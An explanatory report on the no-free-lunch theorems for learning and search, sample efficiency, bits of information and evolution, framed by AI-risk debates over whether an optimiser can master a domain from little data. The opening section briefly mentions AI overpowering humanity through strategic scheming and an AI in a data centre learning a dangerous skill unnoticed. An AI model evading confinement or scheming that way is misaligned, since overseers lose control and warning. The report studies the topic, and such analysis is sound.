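# Learning much from little data: the no-free-lunch theorems, sample efficiency and AI risk

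## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program works out how to do a task from examples or practice, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. How many examples the program needs depends on the task, on the program, and on what the program already contains when it starts. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this question for more than half a century, and people now cite their results when debating whether advanced AI is dangerous.

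The argument depends on the claim that an intelligent optimiser with little information about a domain can quickly become very good at it. An optimiser is any procedure that tries candidates and uses the results to find one that scores well on some measure. The domain might be physics, virology or persuasion. Some critics reply that this is mathematically impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show roughly that no method of learning or search beats any other on average over all possible problems.

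The claim is too vague to be wrong until "little", "quickly" and "very good" are given numbers, and its defenders give very different ones. In *That Alien Message*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligence that thinks of general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, presents a much more modest version. In that version, AI systems first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and design a better learning method. They then learn ordinary jobs from about as much data as a person needs, or less, and automate most work in competitive industries within a year or so.

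Testing any version of the claim means specifying the domain, what the system knows at the start, and how much computing power and calendar time it gets, then counting the observations it receives from that domain and comparing its performance with that of skilled people. When specified this way, the claim can easily be true of one domain and false of another.

The claim matters to AI risk because it affects how much warning there would be. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists sudden, very strong ability at technology design and strategic scheming among the routes by which AI might overpower humanity. In its 2023 safety framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI worried about a burst of capability gains too fast for people to anticipate. The claim also matters for confinement. An AI shut in a data centre cannot easily learn a dangerous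 skill unnoticed if that takes thousands of experiments or conversations, but it might if the skill takes almost none.

### Four questions that people run together

In this report, a learner is any procedure that takes observations and returns predictions or a policy for acting. Whether it can master a domain from little data depends on whether the data contain the answer, whether its prior lets it find the answer, whether it has enough computation to do so, and whether new data can arrive fast enough to fill the gaps. Much of the disagreement arises because people settle one of these questions and treat the others as settled too.

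*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a good minimal example of data that can't answer a question. Someone has three siblings, and the first is male and the second is female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the sex of the third from that statement. A family photograph might settle it, but a photograph is more data. Forethought describes the same gap in office work, where an AI company may have plenty of finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built them. Another ten thousand finished spreadsheets would not necessarily provide the missing information.

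The prior is what a learner favours before it sees the data; machine-learning researchers usually call it inductive bias. For years the standard image-recognition network slid a small window across the picture, so that the same detector worked wherever an object was. The network did not have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner are both cats. Its designers had built that in, so it needed far fewer examples. The pseudonymous essay goes further and treats both built-in structure and earlier learning as knowledge that the system brings along and that had to come from somewhere. That seems right, and it matters for the claim because a system with little information about *one domain* may have a great deal of information about everything else.

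Computation can fail even when the data are complete. A map with distances determines the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Yet with 20 cities there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about two years. The essay overstates the difficulty when it says that no conceivable computer could find exact answers for a couple of hundred cities. Specialised programs have solved particular maps with tens of thousands of cities exactly, by ruling out whole groups of routes at once, though no known method is fast on every map. So even when the answer is in the data, the amount of computation needed to extract it depends heavily on whether the problem has structure that a clever method can use.

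Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be lethal, concede that the speed at which new data arrives can still become the bottleneck. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes rather than 18. They add that a fast thinker can also shorten the hour in the shop by devising quicker tests, running many at once, or finding the answer in old observations.

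Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an office or manual job wore cameras and recorded their screens, four months would yield about 300 years of experience. It worries more about whether firms would hand over the recordings. Pooling recordings this way works for tasks that repeat daily, but it can't answer questions such as what a drug does to patients after five years, because each recording covers only four months.

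### Guessing the rule behind a sequence

A small example makes the remaining terms concrete. Someone reads out a sequence of whole numbers, one at a time, and a learner has to name the rule. The first three are 1, 2, 4. At least four respectable rules begin that way:

| Rule for the *n*th term | First six terms |
|---|---|
| Most pieces of a pancake after *n* − 1 straight cuts | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 |
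| Most pieces of a cake after *n* − 1 flat cuts in any direction | 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 26 |
| Doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
| Most regions of a circle when straight lines join *n* points on its edge | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 |

These four rules are the learner's hypothesis class, the set of explanations it can choose from. All four still fit after three terms, so the learner can only guess.

The sequence follows the circle rule, and its first ten terms are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57, 99, 163, 256. The first five terms rule out the pancake and cake rules, but not doubling. Most people who had seen only those five would bet on doubling, because their prior favours short, familiar rules, and would wrongly predict 32 as the sixth term. The sequence's entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, includes a warning about its misleading start.

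Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy and confidence, given a hypothesis class. Here it is six, the smallest number of terms that is enough to identify the true rule with certainty, whichever of the four rules is true.

A learner's sample efficiency is how few observations it needs to reach a given level of performance. If a learner considers only polynomials of degree four or less, exactly one passes through the first five terms, (*n*<sup>4</sup> − 6*n*<sup>3</sup> + 23*n*<sup>2</sup> − 18*n* + 24)/24, which is the circle rule. This learner therefore predicts 31 as the next term, whereas most people given the same five numbers say 32. It is more sample-efficient on this problem because its prior suits the problem. If the true rule had been doubling, this learner could never have learned it, since no polynomial doubles forever. A learner that knew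 the numbers were counts of regions in a circle could in principle have derived the formula without seeing any of them.

Ten terms are enough to identify the rule only because the class is so small. If the learner can consider every possible formula, the first ten terms don't determine the eleventh. For example, adding *c* × (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − 10) to the circle rule gives a new rule that still fits all ten terms perfectly, because one of the brackets is zero for each of them. At the eleventh term the brackets multiply to 3,628,800, so the right choice of *c* can make the next number anything. A learner that prefers 386, the circle rule's eleventh term, needs a reason beyond the data.

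The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026, offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the disputed claim that an intelligent optimiser needs little data nearly a tautology. Whether anyone can build such an optimiser, and for which domains, remains open.

### Counting information in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose a learner starts with 1,048,576 equally likely hypotheses and asks yes/no questions, each of which splits the remaining hypotheses into equal halves. Ten answers leave 1,024 hypotheses, and twenty leave one, because 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576. Forty such answers would single out one hypothesis in about a trillion.

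Most yes-or-no questions remove less than the ideal half of the probability on average. If the answer is "yes" with probability *p*, a "yes" removes 1 − *p* of the probability and a "no" removes *p*, so the average removed is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is largest, at one half, when *p* is one half. For a question that gets a "yes" one time in ten, it is 18 per cent. A lucky answer can remove far more, such as a "yes" to "is it number 7?", but nobody can count on luck, which is why *That Alien Message* states the limit in terms of what one can expect.

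The number sequence shows that more data doesn't always mean more information. Picking one rule out of four equally likely ones takes two bits of information. The first three terms supply none, because all four rules produce them. The fourth term cuts the four rules to three (about 0.4 bits), the fifth cuts three to two (about 0.6 bits), and the sixth cuts two to one (1 bit). Terms seven to ten add nothing. The same is true of video. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is a very large file containing almost no information.

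Measuring information in bits also shows why data and computation need separate treatment. A hundred ideal answers would be enough to single out one hypothesis among 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, but a computer testing a billion billion hypotheses per second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. The data required grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, while the time needed to test them one by one grows with the number itself.

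### Training, parameters, tokens and rewards

Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the network's outputs fit the data better. A language model trains on text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a unit of text that averages a little less than a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable.

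Parameters and tokens are separate quantities, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's 2022 model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed GPT-3, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* recounts. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay roughly estimates that the leading models of 2026 have 5 trillion parameters and trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

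In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. It tries the task many times, an automatic test called a verifier scores each attempt (for example, by checking the final answer to a sum), and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, one common method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times.

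This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding. If that chance is one in a thousand per attempt, a thousand independent attempts will produce at least one success for training to build on about 63 per cent of the time. At one in a billion, all thousand attempts will almost certainly fail, and a reward given only for complete success doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures. Developers get round this partly by paying human experts to demonstrate the task first. The demonstrations raise the starting probability, but they are also additional data.

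How much data a system needs depends on where the counting starts. Its total data needs cover everything from the start of training, while its marginal data needs cover only the extra data the trained system requires for one new task. A model that has read trillions of tokens and then learns an unfamiliar file format from a single page of instructions has a very large total need and a very small marginal one, so people who disagree about whether it learns from little data can both cite accurate figures.

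## The no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples

The first ten terms of a number sequence don't determine the eleventh, so a learner that expects 386 needs a reason beyond those terms. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the general point in 1739–40, writing that however often two things have gone together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about cases beyond our experience. Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* opens its account of the subject with this remark. Logic can't supply a reason, because the old pattern could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Experience can't supply one either, because the past success of this kind of reasoning supports tomorrow's prediction only if we already trust such reasoning. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains that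 the no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of the point about logic.

Computer scientists ran into the problem when they tried to write programs that generalise. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell argued that a program with no preference among the rules that fit its examples can't classify a case it hasn't seen. If every conceivable rule is allowed, exactly half of those that fit the examples label a new case "yes" and the other half label it "no".

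In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) proved essentially that a learner's good performance in some situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. If performance is measured so that guessing by coin flip scores zero, every learner's total over all situations is also zero. People usually cite Wolpert's version, from *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A year later, Wolpert and William Macready published a separate theorem about search.

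### Wolpert's theorem, and a proof with eight bowls of oatmeal

In the simplest setting there is a finite set of possible inputs, and each has one correct label, yes or no. A target function is a complete list of correct labels, one for every input. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the others. The theorem is that if one averages over all possible target functions, giving each the same weight, every learner has the same expected error on the inputs it has not seen. With two labels that error is one half:

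(1/|*F*|) × Σ<sub>*f* in *F*</sub> error<sub>unseen</sub>(*A*, *f*) = 1/2

Here *F* is the set of all target functions and *A* is any learner. The equation holds for any choice of training inputs that leaves out at least one possible input.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either good or bad, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible target functions. Suppose a learner has tasted five of the eight kinds and all five were bad. The remaining three kinds can be good or bad in eight combinations, all of which are consistent with what the learner has tasted.

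One learner follows the pattern and predicts that the other three kinds are bad too. A second, contrarian learner predicts the opposite of whatever it has seen, so it predicts that all three are good.

| True labels of the three untasted kinds | Pattern-follower: right out of 3 | Contrarian: right out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad, bad | 3 | 0 |
| bad, bad, good | 2 | 1 |
| bad, good, bad | 2 | 1 |
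| good, bad, bad | 2 | 1 |
| bad, good, good | 1 | 2 |
| good, bad, good | 1 | 2 |
| good, good, bad | 1 | 2 |
| good, good, good | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other set of predictions also averages 1.5. For any one untasted kind, the eight combinations form four pairs that differ only on that kind. The learner's prediction for that kind is right in one member of each pair and wrong in the other, so it is right half the time. The same is true of the other two kinds. The argument doesn't depend on the five tasted bowls being bad, so the average is the same over all 256 target functions. It also doesn't depend on how many kinds the learner has tasted, so a learner that has tasted seven still has an even chance of being right about the eighth.

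Letting the learner correct itself doesn't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also consider someone who predicts each morning for three days whether breakfast will be good, knowing how the earlier days turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one.

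Wolpert's favourite illustration compares cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation". Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. It holds back part of the data and keeps the method that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that predicts it *worst*. Averaged over all targets, the two do equally well on unseen inputs. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is difficult to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation does better, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He complains that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation the better choice.

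### The inner-product formula

The equal average tells us nothing about how one learner will do in a world where some targets are likelier than others. For that, Wolpert has a more useful formula, written here for a finite set of targets:

*P*(*c* | *d*) = Σ<sub>*f*, *h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *d*) × *P*(*f* | *d*) × *M*<sub>*c*,*d*</sub>(*f*, *h*)

The left side is the probability that the learner has error *c* on unseen inputs, given training data *d*. On the right side, *P*(*h* | *d*) is the probability that the learner settles on hypothesis *h* after seeing the data. This term describes only the learner, and describes it completely. *P*(*f* | *d*) is the probability that the true target is *f*, given the same data, and doesn't depend on the learner. *M* is 1 if guessing *h* when the truth is *f* gives error *c*, and 0 otherwise.

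Mathematicians call this kind of multiplying and adding up an inner product. In words, a learner does well to the extent that it favours hypotheses close to the targets the world makes likely. Wolpert calls such a learner "aligned" with the world, in a sense unrelated to AI alignment.

In the oatmeal example, the same two learners score differently depending on how likely each combination is. Suppose that in the actual world, once five kinds have turned out bad, there is a 65 per cent chance that the other three are all bad and a 5 per cent chance of each of the other seven combinations. The pattern-follower then gets 0.65 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.4 out of 3 right on average, and the contrarian gets 0.6. If "all good" has the 65 per cent chance instead, the two scores swap. If each combination has a 12.5 per cent chance, both learners again average 1.5.

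Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that a "true" probability distribution over learning problems means anything. If it describes somebody's beliefs, those beliefs need defending. If it describes physical chances, a random physical process must have generated the learning problems, and they see little reason to think one did. This is a fair objection to treating the formula as a description of nature, but a weaker objection to using it for calculation, because the formula gives each learner's score under whatever distribution someone proposes.

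### The textbook version

Many students learn a different theorem under the same name. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, consider a learner that receives *m* labelled examples drawn at random, where *m* is less than half the number of possible inputs. They prove that for every such learner there is a problem with two properties:

- Some rule labels every input correctly, so another learner could succeed.
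- With probability at least 1/7, the learner's error is at least 1/8.

*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) has since given the proof in a form that a computer can check line by line.

The proof reuses the pairing argument from the oatmeal example. It uses 2*m* inputs, each equally likely to come up. The *m* examples cover at most half of them. On the others, the learner's error averages one half over all possible labellings, so its error over the whole set averages at least one quarter. The labellings can't all give an error below the average, so at least one gives an expected error of a quarter or more, and that labelling is the bad problem.

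The fractions 1/8 and 1/7 follow from the previous step's lower bound of 1/4 on the expected error. Error can never exceed 1, so if it reached 1/8 in fewer than one run in seven, the expected error would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, contradicting that bound.

The condition that a learner has fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs is almost always met. Thirty yes/no features already give more than a billion possible inputs, so the theorem covers any learner with fewer than about 537 million examples. The smaller the share of inputs a learner sees, the higher its expected error can be on some problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include an exercise to show that a learner with fewer than one example for every *k* inputs faces some problem where its expected error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2*k*). For *k* = 10 that is 45 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected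 from random guessing.

The learner that succeeds on the bad problem can be trivial, such as one whose hypothesis class contains only the right answer. *Understanding Machine Learning* recommends using prior knowledge to shrink the hypothesis class. Someone new to papayas might guess from other fruit that the tasty ones fall within some range of colour and softness, and consider only rules of that form. If the true rule isn't in the class, some error will remain however many papayas they eat. The learner that considered only polynomials had this problem when the true rule was doubling.

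### Worst case and average case

A worst-case theorem is about the problem on which a given learner does worst. That problem differs from learner to learner, and the theorem doesn't show how often such problems come up in practice. Wolpert's average-case theorem averages a learner's results over every problem, which requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

In the 65 per cent world, the pattern-follower averages 2.4 out of 3, but its worst case is still 0 out of 3, which happens when all the untasted kinds are good. So the textbook theorem is compatible with one learner beating another on nearly every problem that anyone cares about. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot that illustrate how this differs from Wolpert's average. Belot proved that for certain prediction tasks every learner has a superior, which succeeds wherever the first one does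 and in other situations as well, so no learner is best. Under Wolpert's average, no learner has a superior because all learners tie.

The textbook theorem is weaker but much harder to dismiss, because its conclusion doesn't depend on all labellings being equally likely. The proof averages over all labellings only as a step. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this part of the no-free-lunch results should survive: no fixed procedure for drawing conclusions from data succeeds on every problem that some other procedure can solve.

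### What the theorem assumes, and what does not follow from it

Wolpert's tie depends on giving every target the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the label of each unseen input is a fair coin toss, unconnected to anything the learner has seen. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept that Schaffer's law is true but argue that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. In such a universe, past data don't help predict new labels, so all ways of using them are equally good. Some uneven weightings also produce a tie, but only if they keep a certain symmetry between targets.

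Wolpert's 2020 chapter treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, not as a description of our universe. But he argues that appealing to the real world doesn't settle the matter, because an uneven distribution could favour learner *B* as easily as learner *A*, and the tie returns if one averages over all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average gives every distribution equal weight, which repeats the original assumption at a higher level, and that Wolpert needs to justify it. They seem to be right. The tie shows that logic alone can't establish which learner is better, but it gives no reason to expect the two to perform equally well in practice.

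The restriction to unseen inputs matters too. Suppose someone picks a bowl at random from all eight kinds, including the five already tasted. Even when all 256 targets have equal weight, a learner that remembers those five and guesses the rest is right on average 6.5 times out of 8, or 81 per cent, while a learner that ignores everything it tasted averages 50 per cent. Wolpert leaves out seen inputs because he wants to measure generalisation rather than memory. The restriction makes little practical difference with photographs or sentences, since exact repeats are rare.

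The theorem as stated above makes a third assumption, which is easy to miss: each prediction counts as either right or wrong. The result changes if the learner instead gives a probability that the oats are good, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the truth (1 for good, 0 for bad). On an unseen kind, a learner that always gives 0 or 1 has an average penalty of 0.5, while a learner that always gives 0.5 has a penalty of exactly 0.25. The second learner does better under the uniform average, so there is a free lunch with this way of scoring. Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), is about the differences between learners that do exist.

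People often cite the theorem for things that don't follow from it. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) complains that machine-learning researchers use it to support the claim that no single model can be the best at everything, when its content is closer to "you can't learn from data without making assumptions". The theorem allows one learner to be the best on every problem people want to solve, because those problems are a tiny and very unusual sample of all possible targets.

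The theorem also doesn't make standard methods arbitrary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation, which trains the candidate methods on half the data and compares them on the other half. With 10 candidates and 10,000 independent examples from the same source, the expected error of the chosen method is at most about 1.5 percentage points above that of the best candidate, whatever the target. Anti-cross-validation tends to pick the worst candidate instead. The guarantee covers error on all inputs, not only unseen ones, but the difference is small when inputs rarely repeat.

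The guarantee and the tie can both be true because the guarantee is only relative to the best candidate. On almost all of the targets in Wolpert's average, the labels look like random noise and every candidate is wrong about half the time, so choosing the best one gains almost nothing. A few large wins for cross-validation on orderly targets can therefore balance a huge number of tiny losses on noisy ones. Wolpert speculates that such lopsided comparisons might eventually justify preferring cross-validation.

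The tie holds after one example, after seven bowls out of eight, and after a trillion examples, as long as some input remains unseen. If the theorem proved that a learner can't learn much from little data, it would prove the same for a great deal of data, yet in the world we live in, learners plainly do learn much from a great deal of data.

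## The no-free-lunch theorem for search, and what search costs when a problem has structure

Unlike a learner, an optimiser chooses what to try next and only has to find one good candidate, not describe all of them correctly. A chemist looking for a catalyst, for example, doesn't have to know how every rejected compound would have performed. Although this task is easier, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that the tie Wolpert had established for learners has a counterpart in search.

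Their setting is a finite set of candidates, each with a score. An objective function is a complete list of scores, one for every candidate. A black-box search learns about the problem only by trying candidates and seeing their scores. For any two such searches, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and any number of tries *m*:

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*d*<sub>*m*</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*d*<sub>*m*</sub> | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>)

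The sum runs over all objective functions *f*, and *d*<sub>*m*</sub> is any particular sequence of scores from *m* tries, each on a different candidate. So any measure of success that depends only on the scores has the same average for both searches.

Three candidates, A, B and C, are enough to show how the theorem works. Each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objective functions. One search always tries A, then B, then C. The other starts with A, then tries B if A scored 1 and C if A scored 0.

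| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order: first two scores | Reactive search: first two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each search produces each of the four possible pairs of scores on exactly two functions, so each finds a 1 within two tries on six of the eight functions. Reacting to the first score changes which functions produce each pair, but not how many. Once A has scored 0, four functions remain possible. B scores 1 on two of them, and C also scores 1 on two, so A's score gives no reason to prefer either.

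The result seems counterintuitive when there are more candidates. Hill climbing is a common method that looks at the candidates next to the current one and moves to the best of them. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all functions, it finds high scores no faster than a method that always moves to the worst one.

Under the same average, fairly good candidates are easy to find, while extremely rare ones take many tries. If a share *q* of all possible scores counts as good, the chance that *m* tries all miss is (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup> for every search. With *q* at 1 per cent, at least one of 300 tries succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. Random search does at least this well on any single function where 1 per cent of the candidates are good.

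### Tries are not time

In Wolpert and Macready's theorem, only distinct tries count, so a search that keeps no record of what it has tried is not penalized for trying the same candidate twice. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that if repeats do count, search methods no longer tie, because a search that keeps no record loses to one that does.

The theorem also does not cover computing time. Two searches that need the same number of tries can differ a millionfold in how long they take to choose each one. This matters whenever a try takes much more time or money than the computation, as in a laboratory, or much less.

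The theorem also doesn't cover a search that can examine how candidates are scored. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a method that uses the score of a partial solution to show that no way of completing it can be the best. The programs that find the shortest round trip through tens of thousands of cities work roughly this way. In an extreme case, someone who knows that the score of a number *x* is −(*x* − 7)<sup>2</sup> can find the best candidate by algebra without trying any.

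### Which sets of problems produce the tie

Nobody needs to solve all possible problems, so it matters whether searches still tie on a smaller set. *The No Free Lunch and Description Length* (Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, 2001) shows that all searches tie over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which candidate gets which score in any of its functions always produces a function in the set.

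If there are three candidates, A, B and C, the three functions that each give a score of 1 to exactly one candidate form a set that is closed under permutation, and every search needs two tries on average to find the 1. Removing the function in which A scores 1 leaves a set that is no longer closed. Knowing that A never scores 1 now lets a search try B and then C, which takes 1.5 tries on average, while a search that starts with A needs at least 2.5.

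Closed sets are very rare. Igel and Toussaint (2003) counted them in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*. Eight candidates with two possible scores, 0 and 1, give 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 functions, and so 2<sup>256</sup> sets of functions. Shuffling never changes how many candidates score 1, and it can turn any function into any other with the same number of 1s. A closed set must therefore contain all the functions with a given number of 1s or none of them. The number of 1s runs from zero to eight, so there are nine such choices. This gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 closed sets, counting the empty one, or fewer than one set in 10<sup>74</sup>.

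The number is weak evidence about real problems, because nobody gets their problems by drawing a set of functions at random, and the rare closed sets could in principle be the ones that people meet. Igel and Toussaint saw this and gave a better argument. In most practical problems some candidates are neighbours, such as two bridge designs that differ by a millimetre of steel, and one small step never turns the worst possible score into the best. A set of functions that all obey this rule can't be closed, because some shuffle would put the worst candidate next to the best. A limit on the number of separate peaks also prevents a set from being closed. *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (Streeter, 2003) proved that a sufficiently tight limit on the length of a function's description does too.

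When search methods don't all tie, this guarantees only that some method beats another on some measure, which Igel and Toussaint call a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. Which method wins, and by how much, depends on the details. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives a condition, based on neighbouring candidates having similar scores, under which moving between neighbours beats blind search. Wolpert and Macready had already warned that structure justifies choosing a particular method only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the search.

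### An exception for self-play

*Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) shows that some searches are better than others in self-play, even when all problems have equal weight. The players practise against each other to produce a champion, who then faces an opponent they don't control. The champion's score is its payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply.

In their small example, the champion has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is 1/2 or 1. Suppose one reply to each move was tested during practice, giving 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Move 1 then guarantees 1/2, because one reply gives that payoff and no payoff is lower. Move 2 guarantees 1/2 or 1, depending on the untested reply, so its guaranteed payoff averages 3/4 over all remaining possibilities. A player who assumes nothing about the game therefore does better on average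 by picking move 2.

The ordinary theorem fails here because a candidate's score is the minimum of several payoffs, and one try reveals only one of them. A low payoff shows that the move is bad, so further tests of it may be a waste. But the gain can be small. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each move has 99 possible replies. A player who tests nothing has a guaranteed payoff of 0.01 on average. By Wolpert and Macready's formula, testing all 99 replies to one move raises that to about 0.014. Programs that reached superhuman strength at Go through self-play must owe most of their success to regularities in Go rather than to this exception.

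### A hidden string of 100 bits

How much structure can save is easiest to see with a combination lock whose code is a string of 100 ones and zeros. At first the lock gives no feedback except that it opens or stays shut. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of tries for any search that doesn't repeat itself. If *n* of the *N* candidates are solutions and they could be anywhere, it is

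(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

With *N* = 2<sup>100</sup> and *n* = 1, this is about 2<sup>99</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. A reward that comes only at the end of a long chain of correct actions can create the same difficulty.

Now suppose the lock also displays how many of the 100 bits are right. Someone can enter any string, note the number, and then flip the first bit. The new bit is right if the number goes up, and the original was right if it goes down. After the first 99 bits have been tested this way, the last can be worked out from the original number. This takes about 100 tries.

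A cleverer method could find the string in fewer tries, but no intelligence, however great, can average fewer than about 15. The display can show 101 different numbers, so each try supplies at most log<sub>2</sub> 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of information, and identifying the string takes 100 bits. Replacing the simple method with a perfect one would therefore cut the number of tries by at most a factor of seven, while changing the display cut it by a factor of about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

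Most real problems lie between these two locks. If the display counts correct ten-bit blocks instead of correct bits, a search can solve one block at a time, taking about 500 tries per block and about 5,000 in total. A search goes faster when it gets feedback on parts of the answer before the whole is right.

The structure disappears if someone shuffles the display, so that each score appears as often as before but is assigned to strings at random. One string still scores 100 and a hundred strings still score 99, but a score of 99 no longer means that the answer is one flip away. The set of all such shuffles is closed under permutation, so every search again needs 2<sup>99</sup> tries on average. Believing in the wrong structure can be as bad. Someone who thinks that the display counts *wrong* bits will efficiently find the code with every bit flipped.

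Even when structure makes a very good solution easy to find, the best one can be practically impossible to find. Suppose that the display works normally, except that one other string, chosen at random, scores 101. Flipping bits still leads to the string that scores 100, but finding the better one once again takes about 2<sup>99</sup> tries. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002), in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, proved a general version of this result. For any function that a search handles well, there are many others, hardly more complicated, on which the same search does terribly.

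Quantum computers help with the lock that gives no feedback, but less than people often suppose. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that needs about (π/4)√*N* steps, or about 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> for this lock, which would take 28 years at a million steps per second. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani (1997), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that no quantum method can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. Lengthening the code from 100 bits to 200 would therefore make the quantum search about as long as an ordinary search for the 100-bit code.

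### Evolution as a search

Natural selection is the standard example of an optimiser that produced a wide range of capabilities. The candidates are genomes, the score is roughly the number of surviving descendants, and the process involves no foresight. It has produced wings, immune systems, and brains that can learn chess and calculus, even though our ancestors encountered neither while those brains were evolving.

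Blind search couldn't have done this. *The Geologic History of Primary Productivity* (Crockford et al., 2023) estimates that between 10<sup>39</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> cells have ever lived. A modest protein of 100 amino acids has 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, possible sequences, so even if every cell had tested a new one, life would have tried at most about one in 10<sup>90</sup> of them. Evolution must have had something like the helpful display, with partial solutions that already helped organisms survive or reproduce. After the beginning, it also never started from nothing, because each genome retained the results of earlier selection.

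The physicist David MacKay calculated how fast selection can collect information, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). His model is close to the lock that counts correct bits. A genome is a string of *G* bits, and its fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. MacKay compared two ways of reproducing:

- If each child is a mutated copy of one parent, the population gains at most about one good bit per generation.
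- If each child takes every bit at random from one of two parents, which is an idealised form of genetic recombination, the gain can be of the order of √*G* bits per generation.

For a genome with 10<sup>8</sup> bits that matter, a population without recombination gains one bit per generation, while a recombining population gains something like 10,000. If half the bits are good at the start, the recombining population approaches perfection in about 25,000 generations, and the population without recombination needs tens of millions.

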